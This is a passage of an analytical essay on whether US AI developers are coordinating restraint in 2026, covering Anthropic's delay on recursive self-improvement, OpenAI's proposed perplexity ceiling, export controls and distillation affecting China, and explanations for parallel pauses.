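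Anthropic's rule on recursive self-improvement gives a rough idea of how much rivals matter to it. Freedom Bunker reports that when the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before letting that model help develop later ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic proposes to wait at least four times as long if its American competitors must wait too. Competition is not the only reason for the difference, since Amodei describes the 14-day wait as a first experiment.

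### A common measure of capability

OpenAI's proposal would give companies a limit they could all observe. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity and commit not to cross agreed levels until they can understand and monitor AI better (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026)).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model assigns a probability p to the token (a word or part of one) that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, so lower is better. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. OpenAI says a model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further large changes between 0.70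 and 0.68, where the model would give the right token a probability of about one half.

A perplexity ceiling would be hard to apply. Developers use different test data, so a score of 0.7 at one company may not mean the same at another. Perplexity also doesn't capture what a model gains from reasoning step by step, so a company could stay at the ceiling and keep improving its models in other ways. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot see. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI's later essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

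A ceiling of this kind is also a matter of degree, and Schelling thought such matters hard to settle tacitly. But OpenAI both proposed the ceiling and published its own scores, although Pachocki admitted that competitors can see from them where the company stands. Amodei welcomed the measure, though no other developer is reported to have agreed to a limit. Publication might also backfire, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, if a leader learns from it that its rival is close.

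### What the plan asks of China

In his September essay, Amodei made an American slowdown depend on the United States being able to keep China behind, not on Chinese restraint. He argued that Beijing must not overtake America and its allies during a slowdown, and he wanted tighter controls on chips, better protection against model theft and action against distillation. In November he backed three bills in Congress that would tighten export restrictions further, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. In Downs and Rocke's terms, this part of his plan is coercion. The plan's third step envisages coordination with authoritarian governments, but Amodei offered Beijing no American limit in return for a Chinese one.

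Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global AI governance (The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping, but it comes from the newspaper's editorial. An editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, and even weaker evidence of what DeepSeek or Moonshot would do. But it illustrates how an American call for restraint can look from Beijing when it comes with a call for more export controls. The Eisenhower administration dismissed Khrushchev's troop cuts in much the same way.

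ChinaTalk's article suggests that a long American slowdown might slow Chinese developers even if they never chose to reciprocate. It cites an estimate by IFP, an American think-tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories recover about six and a half of those months by distilling American models, which leaves a gap close to the seven months that Epoch AI has measured.

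Because 16 is four doublings, the same estimate implies that American companies would lose only a little over three months of their lead if they gave up half their compute. If they kept developing but released each model six months later, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without an agreement with China.

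The estimate depends heavily on distillation, for which evidence is scarce. Anthropic says that new protections seem to have cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but an American pause will also do less to slow them.

The pauses of 2026 were too short to test whether tacit coordination restrains the American and Chinese programmes. An American company that stops for six weeks gives up a small part of its lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at six to 12 months. It can accept that loss even if Chinese developers show no restraint. Six weeks matters far more between two American companies, so any evidence the pauses provide about coordination concerns American rivals.

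### Coordination or caution among American firms

A quick sequence of matching steps by OpenAI and Anthropic could be read as the beginning of coordination in the United States. OpenAI helped to write the employees' letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Altman matched Amodei's promise on evaluators. OpenAI published its perplexity scores, and Amodei welcomed them. On 30 November, the two companies called for limits on AI within hours of each other. Both had also signed the White House accord.

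Amodei has described how practices can spread between companies without any agreement. When Anthropic hires someone attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This mutual adjustment may explain why American laboratories' safety measures have come to resemble each other. But a company that copies a practice to attract staff will keep it for as long as it attracts them, whether or not its rivals slow down.

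Nearly all the examples also consist of public proposals and promises, which are attempts at explicit coordination and have not yet produced a shared limit. OpenAI cites what it lost by pausing in September as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). Companies would have less need to ask for such standards if they could already count on each other's restraint.

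Public pressure and the companies' own interests explain much of the rest. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause, and several senior safety staff had recently gone. On 3 September the sponsors of state AI laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)). Some readers dismissed Amodei's first essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. That suspicion fits the November delay less well, because Anthropic announced it 11 days after the shares began trading, though a listed company still has a reputation to protect. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained instead that rules written around the few companies able to afford large legal teams would shut out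 newcomers.

Pressure can explain why a company announces a pause, but it does not explain the April freeze well, because the freeze offered little publicity. Caution explains the April freeze, the August pauses and the November delay, as well as what the companies waited for before they resumed. The incidents gave OpenAI and Anthropic similar reasons to be careful in the same weeks, which led to parallel behaviour.

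January 2027 should provide a better test. If Anthropic begins pretraining once its new safeguards are ready, it will have decided for itself how long to hold back, but if it begins before they are finished because Google or OpenAI has pulled ahead, competition will have determined the date. If another American company postpones its own training run while Anthropic waits, and says it will resume when Anthropic does, that would be the first clear case of one developer holding back because another had.
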